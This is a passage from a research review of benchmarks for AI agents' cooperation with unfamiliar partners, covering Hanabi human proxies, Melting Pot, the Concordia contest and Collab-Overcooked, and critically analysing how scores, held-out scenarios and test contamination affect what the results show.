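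All the comparisons with human games are limited because those games contain only situations that people reached with other people. An unfamiliar agent will lead the proxy into other situations, where the clone has no human moves to imitate, so staying close to the clone doesn't keep the proxy close to human behavior. The rest of the proxy's behavior there comes from self-play, which is also how agents pick up private conventions. The second stage clearly makes the proxies more robust, but it's unknown whether they respond to a strange partner as a person would.

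### The challenge and its first results

The challenge team keeps the proxies and most of the data private to stop designers from fitting their agents to the proxies. Entrants get 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games for training. They register in advance and receive a key for one run of 1,000 games, which their agent plays with the proxies over the internet. The interface shows the agent only what a player at the table could see. In an optional second task, the agent predicts people's moves in unpublished games.

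The first leaderboard compares methods from the literature. Off-belief learning, Other-Play, ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play (here with 144 training partners) used no human data. Three methods used the published games: cloning, cloning followed by reinforcement learning (also used to build the proxies), and training an agent to partner a clone. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, was given a text description of the game and had no special training for Hanabi.

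| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (level 4) | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Trained to partner a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
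| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Cloning | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *The proxies themselves* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

In two-player games, off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies' own score without training on any human games; the researchers had no trained three-player version to test. The methods that used the small public data set did worse, and Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to make good use of so few games. With the full data set, an agent trained to partner a clone scored 22.59 in two-player games, almost matching the proxies, so the test depends on keeping that data private.

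The medians help explain the low averages. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in at least half of its two-player games even when told the conventions, so the games where it scored above zero must have averaged nearly 20 points or more. Its main problem was making three wrong plays.

DeepSeek-R1 also has the highest three-player scores in the table, but it played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents. If its games mostly ended either at zero or near 19 points, the standard error of its average is about 0.8. Noise could therefore easily explain its 0.6-point lead over the next method, but not its 11-point deficit in two-player games. Language models have also improved a lot since early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

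The table ranks individual agents more reliably than it ranks methods. The self-play and fictitious co-play entries each come from one training run. Since one bad agent can lower a method's average, as in the Hanabi experiments with Other-Play, another run could change the order in the middle of the table.

The agents ranked very differently on the optional task of predicting people's moves. The agent trained only by cloning was best at predicting moves in two-player games but had the lowest score when playing with the proxies. The agent trained to partner a clone was among the worst at prediction but came second in the game. Imitating people and working well with them are separate skills, which is also a reason not to judge a proxy by its accuracy alone.

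These scores are from the launch in 2025. According to the AH2AC2 announcement, the leaderboard updates automatically after each run. The live version, linked in the AH2AC2 documentation, is the place to find the best known score to compare a new agent with.

### Whom the proxies represent

The people whose games were used to build the proxies are not typical Hanabi players. Their recorded games all follow the H-Group conventions, a system that players on Hanab Live write down and teach to newcomers. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the conventions are a collection of techniques that players learn and combine in different ways, so the data still contain a variety of styles.

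Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, provide a way to check how much these players rely on conventions. They use a measure from *The Convention Gap* (2026). Whenever someone plays a card, a program calculates the exact probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Then

$$\text{convention gap} = \text{average predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}$$

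A player who reads more into a hint than its literal content will fail less often than predicted. The gap between predicted and actual failure rates also grows when a partner chooses to hint at playable cards, so it doesn't measure convention alone. The gap was 27.6 percentage points in the challenge's public two-player games, compared with 1.6 for the first level of off-belief learning, which is trained to take hints literally, and 21.7 for the fifth.

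People also used hints about one card to tell a partner to play a different one, a signal the agents hardly learned. In the public games, plays that followed a colour hint of this kind made up 1.1% of all plays and failed 49 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. A proxy that lacked this signal could still match people's moves almost as often as one that had it.

The challenge's games also have unusually high scores. The two-player games used to train the proxies average 23.09 points, compared with 18.52 for a wider sample of 425 games from the same website. The colour signals just described came up more than twice as often in the wider sample. Fukushima and Puphal caution that even the wider sample shows taught play, so it isn't evidence of how people in general play. A good score with the proxies is therefore evidence about strong players from one community,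 and much weaker evidence about a family playing at home.

Each game size also has only two proxies, which were built from the same data with the same method and play well with each other. If an agent's average score varied between human partners with a standard deviation of 3 points, testing it with two partners would give its overall average a standard error of about 2 points, however many games it played.

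A human proxy trained on thousands of pooled games may not have the consistent habits of any one player. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the proxies keep track of the game so far and can respond to a partner's style. But they accept that the real validation, which would compare how people play with the proxies and with other people, has yet to be done.

### Do rankings with artificial partners carry over to people?

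An imperfect proxy for a person can still help a designer choose between agents if it ranks them in the same order as people would. The evidence on whether proxies do this is thin and mixed. The ZSC-Eval rankings agreed well with human results, but only for five methods in two kitchens. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no correlation (0.05) in Hanabi between agents' scores with other kinds of AI and the teamwork ratings that 241 people gave them, once an agent that played at random was excluded.

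*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a trial designed to test the question directly. The game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

Their artificial partners use no recordings of people. They learn by reinforcement learning, but with limits taken from research on human perception and movement:

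- The partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect.
- After each action it has to wait a further 120 to 150 milliseconds on average before it can start another.
- It notices a change in speed or tilt only if the change is large enough, with a threshold that differs from partner to partner.

The researchers compared these partners with 20 people, who each played ten rounds alone. The limited partners played more like people than unlimited ones did, but were still easy to tell from people. Across 22 features of play, the limited partners were at a distance of 4.12 from people and the unlimited ones at 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart. The limited partners pressed the side thrusters for about as long as people did, but they corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, while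 people took 286.

Simmons and colleagues trained main-engine agents with 45 of these partners and compared them with agents trained by three other methods: using a population of fully trained partners, using fictitious co-play, and training both players together. They tested every agent with new partners of all four kinds. The last column below is calculated from their published averages.

| Agent trained with | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | Other kinds, without the limited partners |
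|---|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | 266.6 |
| Ordinary population | 277.9 | 242.9 | 267.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 257.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | 247.3 |

When the method of generating partners changed, the agents from the ordinary population lost 35 points, the fictitious co-play agents lost 48, and the agents that Simmons and colleagues trained with limited partners gained 63. Simmons and colleagues take this as a sign that only the first two groups depend on how their training partners were made.

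Much of the contrast comes from the limited partners, with whom every agent did worst. These partners count as familiar for one method and unfamiliar for the other three. Without them, the ordinary population's loss shrinks from 35 points to 10 and fictitious co-play's from 48 to about 23. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the changes aren't directly comparable. When they compared agents on partners unfamiliar to both, their method matched the ordinary population and fictitious co-play and beat only joint training.

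The results still show how much a cross-play score depends on how the partners were made. If each method were judged only on new partners of its own kind, fictitious co-play would come first and the limited-partner method last. Averaged over all four kinds of partner, fictitious co-play scores 244 and the limited-partner method scores 251.

The planned trial will recruit 100 people through a university. Each person will play 20 rounds alone, 20 with an agent from each of the four methods in random order, and 20 more alone, which takes about 20 minutes in total. The researchers will train ten agents per method, and each agent will play with ten people. They will analyse the scores with the model

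$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_j + u_i + v_{j,k_i} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y* is person *i*'s average score with method *j*, β₀ is the average for the reference method, and βⱼ is the difference that method *j* makes. The term *u* accounts for the person's skill, *v* for the particular agent *k* the person met, and ε for everything else. Including *v* keeps one lucky training run from being mistaken for a better method.

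The trial will be a weak test of the ranking itself. Three of the four methods are nearly tied in cross-play, with averages between 244 and 252, so the only clear prediction is that joint training will also come last with people. That would happen a quarter of the time if the methods' order with people were random. The researchers could get a better test from the 40 individual agents by checking whether those that do best in cross-play also do best with people, including among agents trained by the same method.

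People also have time to adapt to each agent over their 20 rounds with it, so the first few rounds are the closest to a test with strangers. In their October 2026 paper, Simmons and colleagues describe the trial as approved but not yet run.

### Language models as simulated people

Language models can stand in for a person without any recordings from the task. A tester describes the situation in words and asks the model what it would do. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, checked this method against a study of when people trust an AI system. In that study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The study produced 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of certainty.

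Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral Small came closest to the rates at which people relied on the AI agent, but it was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. When the agent sounded certain about a mathematics question, people relied on it 90% of the time and Mistral Small 43%. For law questions, people relied on it 83% of the time and the largest model 2%.

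A simulated person could get the overall level of trust wrong and still show which conditions raise or lower it, so the researchers also compared the differences between subjects. Mistral Small's error on these differences was 8.3 points. A repeat of the study with another 50 people would be off by about 3.5 points, if we treat every decision as independent. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of 4.6 points, and no model beat that in the main comparison. The smallest model matched that error by always choosing to look the answer up, but this put its reliance rates 50 points too low.

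Adding descriptions of different kinds of people to the prompt didn't reliably help. For one model it cut the error in the overall rates from 38 points to 20, but raised the error in the differences between subjects from 10 points to 17.

Wang and Hu did not test any leading commercial models, and their human data come from one small study for which only averages are available. Their audit shows that the models they tested are poor substitutes for people in this task, but it does not show how well stronger models would do.

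In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison that included newer models. They had ten language models take part in reconstructions of 12 well-known human experiments, including economic games about trust and sharing. They tried four ways of instructing each model, from no description of a person to a full life story. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the simulated effects are exactly as large as the human ones, the best combination of model and instructions scored 0.29.

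The instructions also had opposite effects in different experiments. In experiments on individual thinking, giving Gemini 3 Flash a life story raised its agreement with people about whether an effect exists, from 0.50 to 0.67. In experiments on strategic interaction, which are closest to a test of cooperation, the same change lowered agreement from 0.51 to 0.20. A tester who tunes a simulated person on one task therefore needs new human data before using it on another.

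## Melting Pot: testing agents whose interests partly conflict

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all players share one score, so an agent cannot gain while its partner loses. In most Melting Pot games, each player receives its own reward. An agent can raise its score by cooperating with the others or by free-riding on their work, and it is often impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### The protocol

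*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each test, called a scenario, from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the game world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of players unfamiliar to the agents being tested. Each scenario also fixes how many players come from each group. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

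A test works as follows:

1. Researchers train a population of agents on the substrate by any method they like, without the background players.
2. For each game, the test draws some players at random from this population. These are the tested players, which Leibo and colleagues call focal players. Because the draw is random, the researchers can't count on a particular agent being there to do a particular job.
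3. Background players take the remaining seats.
4. The score is the average reward of the tested players.

If *m* is the number of tested players and *R* is a player's expected total reward, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tested}} R_i$$

The background players' rewards don't count toward the score. In resident mode, the tested players are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they still cooperate among a few unfamiliar background players. In visitor mode, the tested players are the minority and have to adapt to the background players' habits. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each. In a further test, called universalization, every player is a copy of the same agent.

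Melting Pot holds out only the other players. The agents have had unlimited practice on the map, so a good score is not evidence that they would do well on new maps.

The background players are mostly trained agents too. Their designers reward them for a particular behaviour, such as cleaning, and add a short script that switches between behaviours to create more complex habits. One such player cleans only while others are cleaning. Making new players takes much less work than making a new game, which is how a small team could produce so many scenarios.

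### Clean Up

In the substrate Clean Up, seven players share an orchard beside a river. Players earn 1 point for each apple they eat. The river gets dirtier at a constant rate, which slows apple growth and eventually stops it. Players can clean the river, but only from close by, so a player who is cleaning isn't eating. They can also zap each other with a beam that removes the victim for 50 steps. Games last 1,000 steps.

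In one resident scenario, four tested players join three background players who eat apples and never clean. If the four earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, the score is their average, 25, regardless of what the background players earn.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement learning methods. Each method had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. For comparison, they trained exploiters, which are selfish agents trained directly on the test scenario. The table shows the scores for one method, V-MPO, and for the exploiters.

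| Who else is in the game | Tested players | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the training game) | 7 | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Four altruists who mostly clean | 3 | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Three free riders who never clean | 4 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| One player who cleans if another does | 6 | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
| Nobody (seven copies of one agent) | 7 | 0.9 | 13.5 | – |

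The selfish agents earned nothing among themselves, because apples don't grow without enough cleaning. Among altruists they scored 280.5, and the exploiter scored 722.6. Eating while others clean is the best response in that scenario, so a high score there shows that an agent can recognise an opportunity, but not that it would do its share of the cleaning. With another method, OPRE, the selfish agents outscored the prosocial ones among altruists, 331 to 291.

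The last row helps to explain why the prosocial agents did so badly with free riders. A group of seven earned 188.6 per player, but seven copies of one agent earned only 13.5, which suggests that some agents had specialised in cleaning and others in eating. A random draw can then leave out the cleaners. If two of the seven agents clean, for instance, a draw of four will contain neither of them about a quarter of the time:

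$$\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^4 \approx 0.26$$

The free riders also eat some of the apples, so part of the fall from 188.6 to 28.4 was unavoidable. The size of that part is unknown. The exploiter's score is meant to show the best achievable result, but the exploiter learned to act selfishly and scored zero. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

### High scores without cooperation

Collaborative Cooking, Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, rewards every player when someone delivers a soup. In the Passable kitchen, each cook can reach everything and make soup alone. In the Impassable kitchen, a counter separates the cooks, so nobody can finish a soup without help. In each kitchen, scenario 0 puts one tested player with three background cooks, and scenario 1 puts three tested players with one background cook.

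| Tested player | Passable, scenario 0 | Passable, scenario 1 | Impassable, scenario 0 | Impassable, scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 247.8 | 108.8 | 198.6 | 0.0 |
| A3C (selfish) | 252.2 | 108.9 | 211.7 | 0.2 |
| V-MPO (selfish) | 161.5 | 67.3 | 125.0 | 0.0 |
| Exploiter | 268.0 | 118.3 | 268.9 | 34.0 |

In Passable scenario 0, a player that presses buttons at random scores 92% as much as one trained on the scenario itself, because the three background cooks make the soup. A3C's score of 252.2 is therefore not a strong result, since the random player scores 247.8 and A3C scores 0.0 with its own copies and training partners. V-MPO did much worse than random. Agapiou and colleagues found the same pattern in the later version of the game. They explain that the random player did best by "staying out of the way", while the trained agents hindered competent cooks. In the Impassable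 kitchen with a single background cook, agents get much less of this help, and all except the exploiter score close to zero.

Rescaling the scores can hide the problem. Leibo and colleagues convert each result to a scale from 0 for the worst agent in a scenario to 1 for the best. In Passable scenario 0, V-MPO is the worst, so the random player gets

$$\frac{247.8 - 161.5}{268.0 - 161.5} \approx 0.81$$

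Agapiou and colleagues report a related distortion in the game Coins, where players hurt each other by collecting coins of the wrong colour. The random player's score was so far below zero that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

In other scenarios, the score rewards uncooperative behaviour. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens before they meet. In the 2021 version, two cooperators earn 3 points each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting against a cooperator therefore raises the defector's reward but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4. When a single tested player joins seven unconditional cooperators, only that player's reward counts. Selfish A3C agents scored 30.9 in this scenario and prosocial ones scored 5.7, although the prosocial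 agents had earned almost three times as much as the selfish ones when each type played with its own kind (20.0 versus 7.1).

Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to the prosocial agents having met only cooperators in training, which left them easy for defectors to exploit. But exploitation cannot fully explain the results in Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag gives a reward of 4 if the partner joins in and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare always gives 2. Prosocial OPRE agents scored 2.4 among hare hunters, compared with 26.4 for selfish agents. They also trailed by 16.4 to 34.1 when every background player hunted stags and no one could exploit them. Agents that learn from the group's average reward may learn to let others earn it, a known difficulty that Leibo and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper.

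Both versions of the benchmark recommend the background players' average reward as a secondary measure. In the 2021 results, this average was generally higher when the visitors were prosocial. A tester who reports it alongside the main score can distinguish an agent that benefits the background players from one that gains at their expense.

### The 2023 contest

A public contest tested the protocol with designers who were trying to win. It drew over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, according to Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) in *Melting Pot Contest*. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked the teams by the tested players' average reward.

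The contest used four substrates, including Clean Up and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. In the third, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players prefer different colours of berry, but berries ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour. In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls that produce rewards and can break into each other's rooms.

| Phase | Scenarios | Games per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
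|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out ones | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams could study the background players' code. In the practice phase, they saw only their scores, but they had ten days to adjust their agents in response. The 12 practice scenarios also counted in the final, so nearly a quarter of the final test was not strictly held out. Ranking teams on the other 39 scenarios alone would have avoided this problem.

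The winning entry involved no learning. Its designers wrote separate rules for each game, watched the results and fixed what went wrong. Trivedi and colleagues describe these rules in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*:

- In Clean Up, the agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the game. The cleaners switch to eating when they see no more dirt or enough other players in the water.
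- In Territory: Rooms, they start with a fixed routine of turns and beam shots. A neighbour that doesn't perform the routine must be a stranger, and they attack strangers within reach.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they collect "defect" tokens whenever they can see any.

The line at the wall and the opening routine are pure conventions, like those that self-play agents develop by accident in Hanabi. They help here because many scenarios contain several tested players, all from the same team. The score in those scenarios therefore reflects both how well agents cope with strangers and how well they coordinate with teammates. Another of the top six teams planned to mark its agents in Allelopathic Harvest by turning them blue, an unpopular colour, but it mixed up the colour codes and did badly in that game.

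The other high-ranking entries included reinforcement learning with extra rewards for useful behaviour, training on the team's total reward, and mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning.

The final ranking depended much more on what the organisers counted than on how they averaged the games. When they dropped the best and worst quarter of the results, the order stayed the same, though the scores were closer. The top two teams had excelled in a few substrates and done very badly in others, and Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a ranking based on the scores in each substrate would have kept such entries from winning. Teams whose agents earned a lot often left the background players with little, especially teams that used hand-written rules. In one recorded game of Territory: Rooms, two tested agents eliminated the only background player and then divided up its land, which counts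 as a success under the main score.

The main contest report gives the number of teams that scored above the baseline in each phase, but not how much each team's score changed from public to held-out scenarios. The number was eight in every phase, so there is no sign of a collapse. But they may not have been the same eight teams, and a team could lose much of its lead and still stay above the baseline.

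A small drop would also be weak evidence of adaptability, because the organisers drew the held-out scenarios from the same distribution as the public ones, varying details such as the number of tested players and the mix of background players. They later suspected that the two sets were too similar. The Overcooked agents trained across many kitchens had the same advantage, because their "new" test kitchens reused the wall patterns from training.

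### Did the best scorers have the strongest prosocial abilities?

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 26 submissions on the 51 final scenarios to identify the abilities behind the contest scores. The organisers had marked which of 16 demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness, were present in each scenario. Some demands always appeared together, so the researchers removed the duplicates. They then kept only the seven demands that went with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand makes a scenario harder.

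For each submission, the model estimates one ability θ for every demand *j*, and a base chance ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the prediction for scenario *i* is

$$\text{predicted score}_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if scenario } i \text{ has demand } j \\ \rho & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

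Because the model multiplies the seven terms, strength in one ability can't cancel out weakness in another. The fitting procedure starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each ability, then shifts the estimates towards values that match the observed scores. The table compares the winner's best entry with a lower-scoring one from Team 4.

| Estimate | Winning entry | Team 4 entry |
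|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Visitor | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Time pressure | 0.39 | 0.59 |

In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts about 0.29 for the winning entry (0.837⁷) and 0.22 for Team 4's. If reciprocity is the only demand, the prediction for the winning entry halves to 0.14, while Team 4's rises only slightly, to about 0.23, so Team 4's entry ranks higher.

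The best scorers didn't consistently have the strongest prosocial abilities. The seven demands predicted scores poorly for several entries, so Tešić and colleagues interpret only the profiles that explain more than a quarter of the variation. Even among these, some lower-scoring entries were clearly better at reciprocity and convention following than some higher-scoring ones. High scorers stood out for their base chance, meaning they did well where the marked demands were absent. The researchers think leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation, though a high base chance could also reflect general skill at the games.

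The profiles are less direct evidence about prosocial behaviour than their labels suggest. The model estimates reciprocity from how much the tested players earned in scenarios marked "reciprocity", not from whether they returned favours, and an agent can earn a lot in those scenarios by exploiting the others. The labels "visitor" and "time pressure" describe situations rather than social virtues. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out the substrate. If the reciprocity marks are concentrated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the winning entry was weak, that entry's low reciprocity estimate may partly reflect one badly chosen rule for one game.

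The estimates are also less certain than they look. The researchers divided each entry's 80 games per scenario into 16 blocks of five, fitted the model to 80% of the blocks and checked it on the rest. Because they split blocks rather than scenarios, they mostly checked the model on more games from scenarios it had already been fitted to, which doesn't show that the profiles predict scores in new scenarios. Treating 16 blocks from one scenario as separate observations also makes the intervals too narrow, including the interval of 0.38 to 0.45 for the winner's reciprocity. Leaving whole scenarios, or a whole substrate, out of the fitting and testing on those would be a stronger check.

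### What a published set can still measure

Agapiou and colleagues argue that unless agents are tested with unfamiliar players, researchers can easily mistake agents that have merely adjusted to each other for agents that have improved. They add that a common test lets researchers train agents however they like, except on the test scenarios. They chose the tested players' average reward as the score because it works in every game, whereas the total reward of all players is always zero in a purely competitive one. They also say the test set can grow, since better learning methods produce better background players.

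This defence is sound while designers don't know the test's background players. Once the scenarios are public, designers can tune their agents to them without breaking the rule. The exploiters' scores give a rough idea of how much this could gain. In the Territory: Rooms scenario where one tested player joined eight aggressive players, the best ordinary agent in the 2021 results scored 27.3, while an exploiter trained on that scenario scored 273.4. Tuning a few settings would normally gain less than direct training, but the hand-written contest entry shows that careful study can raise scores substantially.

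Low scores on a public set are still informative, because an agent that fails with players its designers could study gives little reason to expect it will cope with players they couldn't. The scenarios can also show why an agent fails, as the universalization test did for the specialists in Clean Up. Methods can still be compared if every team has the same access and tunes with similar effort. Even so, the ranking can change for reasons unrelated to social skill. V-MPO came first in 2021, ahead of OPRE and A3C. In 2022 a modified A3C came first, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute mainly to an added component that rescales rewards.

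A high score on a public set is much weaker evidence of how an agent will do with strangers. To test that, a tester needs background players that the designers haven't studied, preferably made by another team with another method. The tester also has to introduce them after the designers have finished their agents. The contest's 51 scenarios could be used this way only once, and the organisers planned to publish them afterwards. For their next contest they chose Concordia, which applies the same protocol to language models.

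## Testing language models as teammates

Concordia turns its games into stories. Players say in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model, called the game master, decides what happens next. Agents built on language models usually enter such a game without practice and have to start cooperating as soon as they have read a description. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, has often played millions of steps on the map where researchers test it.

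Unlike copies of a reinforcement learning agent, copies of a language model have normally never played the game together, so they have to work out a plan on the spot. A good self-play score is therefore better evidence of cooperation for language models than for reinforcement learning agents. It is still weak evidence about how well a model would cooperate with people or a different model, because the copies learned from the same text and tend to reason alike.

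### What a model may have read

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent can keep a test layout out of its training. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and a tester usually can't search these collections for the test. Researchers call a test contaminated if it appears in the training data. The five original Overcooked kitchens have been public since 2019. Players on Hanab Live write down their Hanabi conventions for newcomers, and textbooks explain the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. New benchmarks add to this public material. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) published 1,520 Hanabi games played by language models, including the models' reasoning.

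Knowing the rules in advance is harmless, because it gives a model no unfair advantage over a person who has just learned them. Knowing a published convention helps only with partners who follow it. Memorized solutions are the most serious problem, because a model that can reproduce the right moves, like the StarCraft agents that saw only the clock, may not need to pay attention to its partner.

Researchers can check whether a model is remembering a public task by writing a new one with the same structure but different names, numbers and setting, and testing the model on both. If it does much better on the public version, it is probably remembering. Equal scores are evidence against this but not proof, since the model may have learned the general solution from the public version.

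### The Concordia Contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that ran in late 2024. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The teams wrote only the code around the language model. This code controls what the agent stores in memory, which questions the model answers before the agent acts, and how the agent does calculations. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from June 2024, so no team could win by paying for a stronger one. The ranking therefore reflects differences in the teams' code, and it may not hold for other models.

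The contest had five substrates. The organisers had tagged them in advance with the abilities they thought each one required.

| Substrate | What the players do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, some of which may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
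| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

As in Melting Pot, each scenario combined a substrate with a background population, in resident or visitor mode. To avoid Melting Pot's problem of rewarding selfish play, the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. They also included some uncooperative players and some chances to exploit irrational ones.

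Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested them on 14 hidden ones. The hidden scenarios used the same five substrates with different times, places and numbers of players, and with some new background players. The organisers ranked the agents by Elo rating, and the top five played each other and a baseline called the rational agent in a cross-play round.

| Agent | Elo on hidden scenarios | Rank among 26 | Elo in cross-play | Rank among 6 |
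|---|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| *Rational agent (baseline)* | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |

The leader on the hidden scenarios came last in cross-play, behind the baseline. Three other ways of counting the cross-play results put it fourth, but they agreed on the top three. The first-round ratings were also very close. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins against an opponent is

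$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{difference}/400}}$$

so a lead of 26 points means that first place would beat fifth only 54% of the time. The reversal may therefore partly reflect noise. It may also reflect design. The code for megamind picks a personality to counter its opponents, while cgcal's looks for common ground with the other players without forgetting its own profit. Two designs in one tournament are too few to tell.

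Two other teams tried to recognise copies of their own agent and cooperate with them, a trick that had helped the winners of the Melting Pot contest. These two teams finished 20th and 23rd.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five clearly beat the baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios tagged with persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest tests the abilities it was designed for.

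The tags can't support such specific conclusions if each scenario has the tags of its substrate. Only Pub Coordination has the "coordination" tag, so any difficulty with coordination could equally be a difficulty with that game. Every substrate except Haggling has the "persuasion" tag, so the tag's effect is largely a comparison between Haggling and the other substrates. Five substrates can separate at most four effects from the overall average, but there are eight tags, so the estimates also depend on the statistical model's prior assumptions. A low score can also mean that the theoretical maximum was unreachable with those particular background players.

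Smith and colleagues present the contest as a way to measure general cooperative intelligence, meaning the ability to find and use opportunities for mutual gain across varied partners and settings. The hidden scenarios support a claim about new players and new details in the five kinds of situation the teams had practised on, but they provide no direct evidence about a sixth kind. Holding out a whole substrate until the final would have been a better test.

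Even for familiar situations, the sample is small. The published average has a standard error of 0.005, but if average scores differed between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, choosing another 14 scenarios would shift the average by about 0.05, ten times as much. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that 14 scenarios cover only a small part of the range of cooperative situations. They also report that several participants said they scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which may be a sign of overfitting. All the scenarios are now public, so they no longer work as a hidden test for newer models.

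### Collab-Overcooked

Counting each agent's contribution can show where cooperation breaks down. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Overcooked for language models so that neither cook can finish alone. One cook has the chopping board and blender, and the other has the pot, the oven and the serving area. Only one of them knows the recipe. They pass food across a counter and talk in ordinary language. The 30 tasks span six levels of difficulty, and harder tasks need more joint actions. Teams have one and a half times the shortest possible completion time to finish each task.

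Besides the success rate, the researchers compare what each cook did with a correct sequence of actions. If the sequence has *m* actions, the cook performed *n*, and *d* of those match the sequence in order from its start, then

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,d}{m + \beta^2 n}, \qquad \beta = 0.95$$

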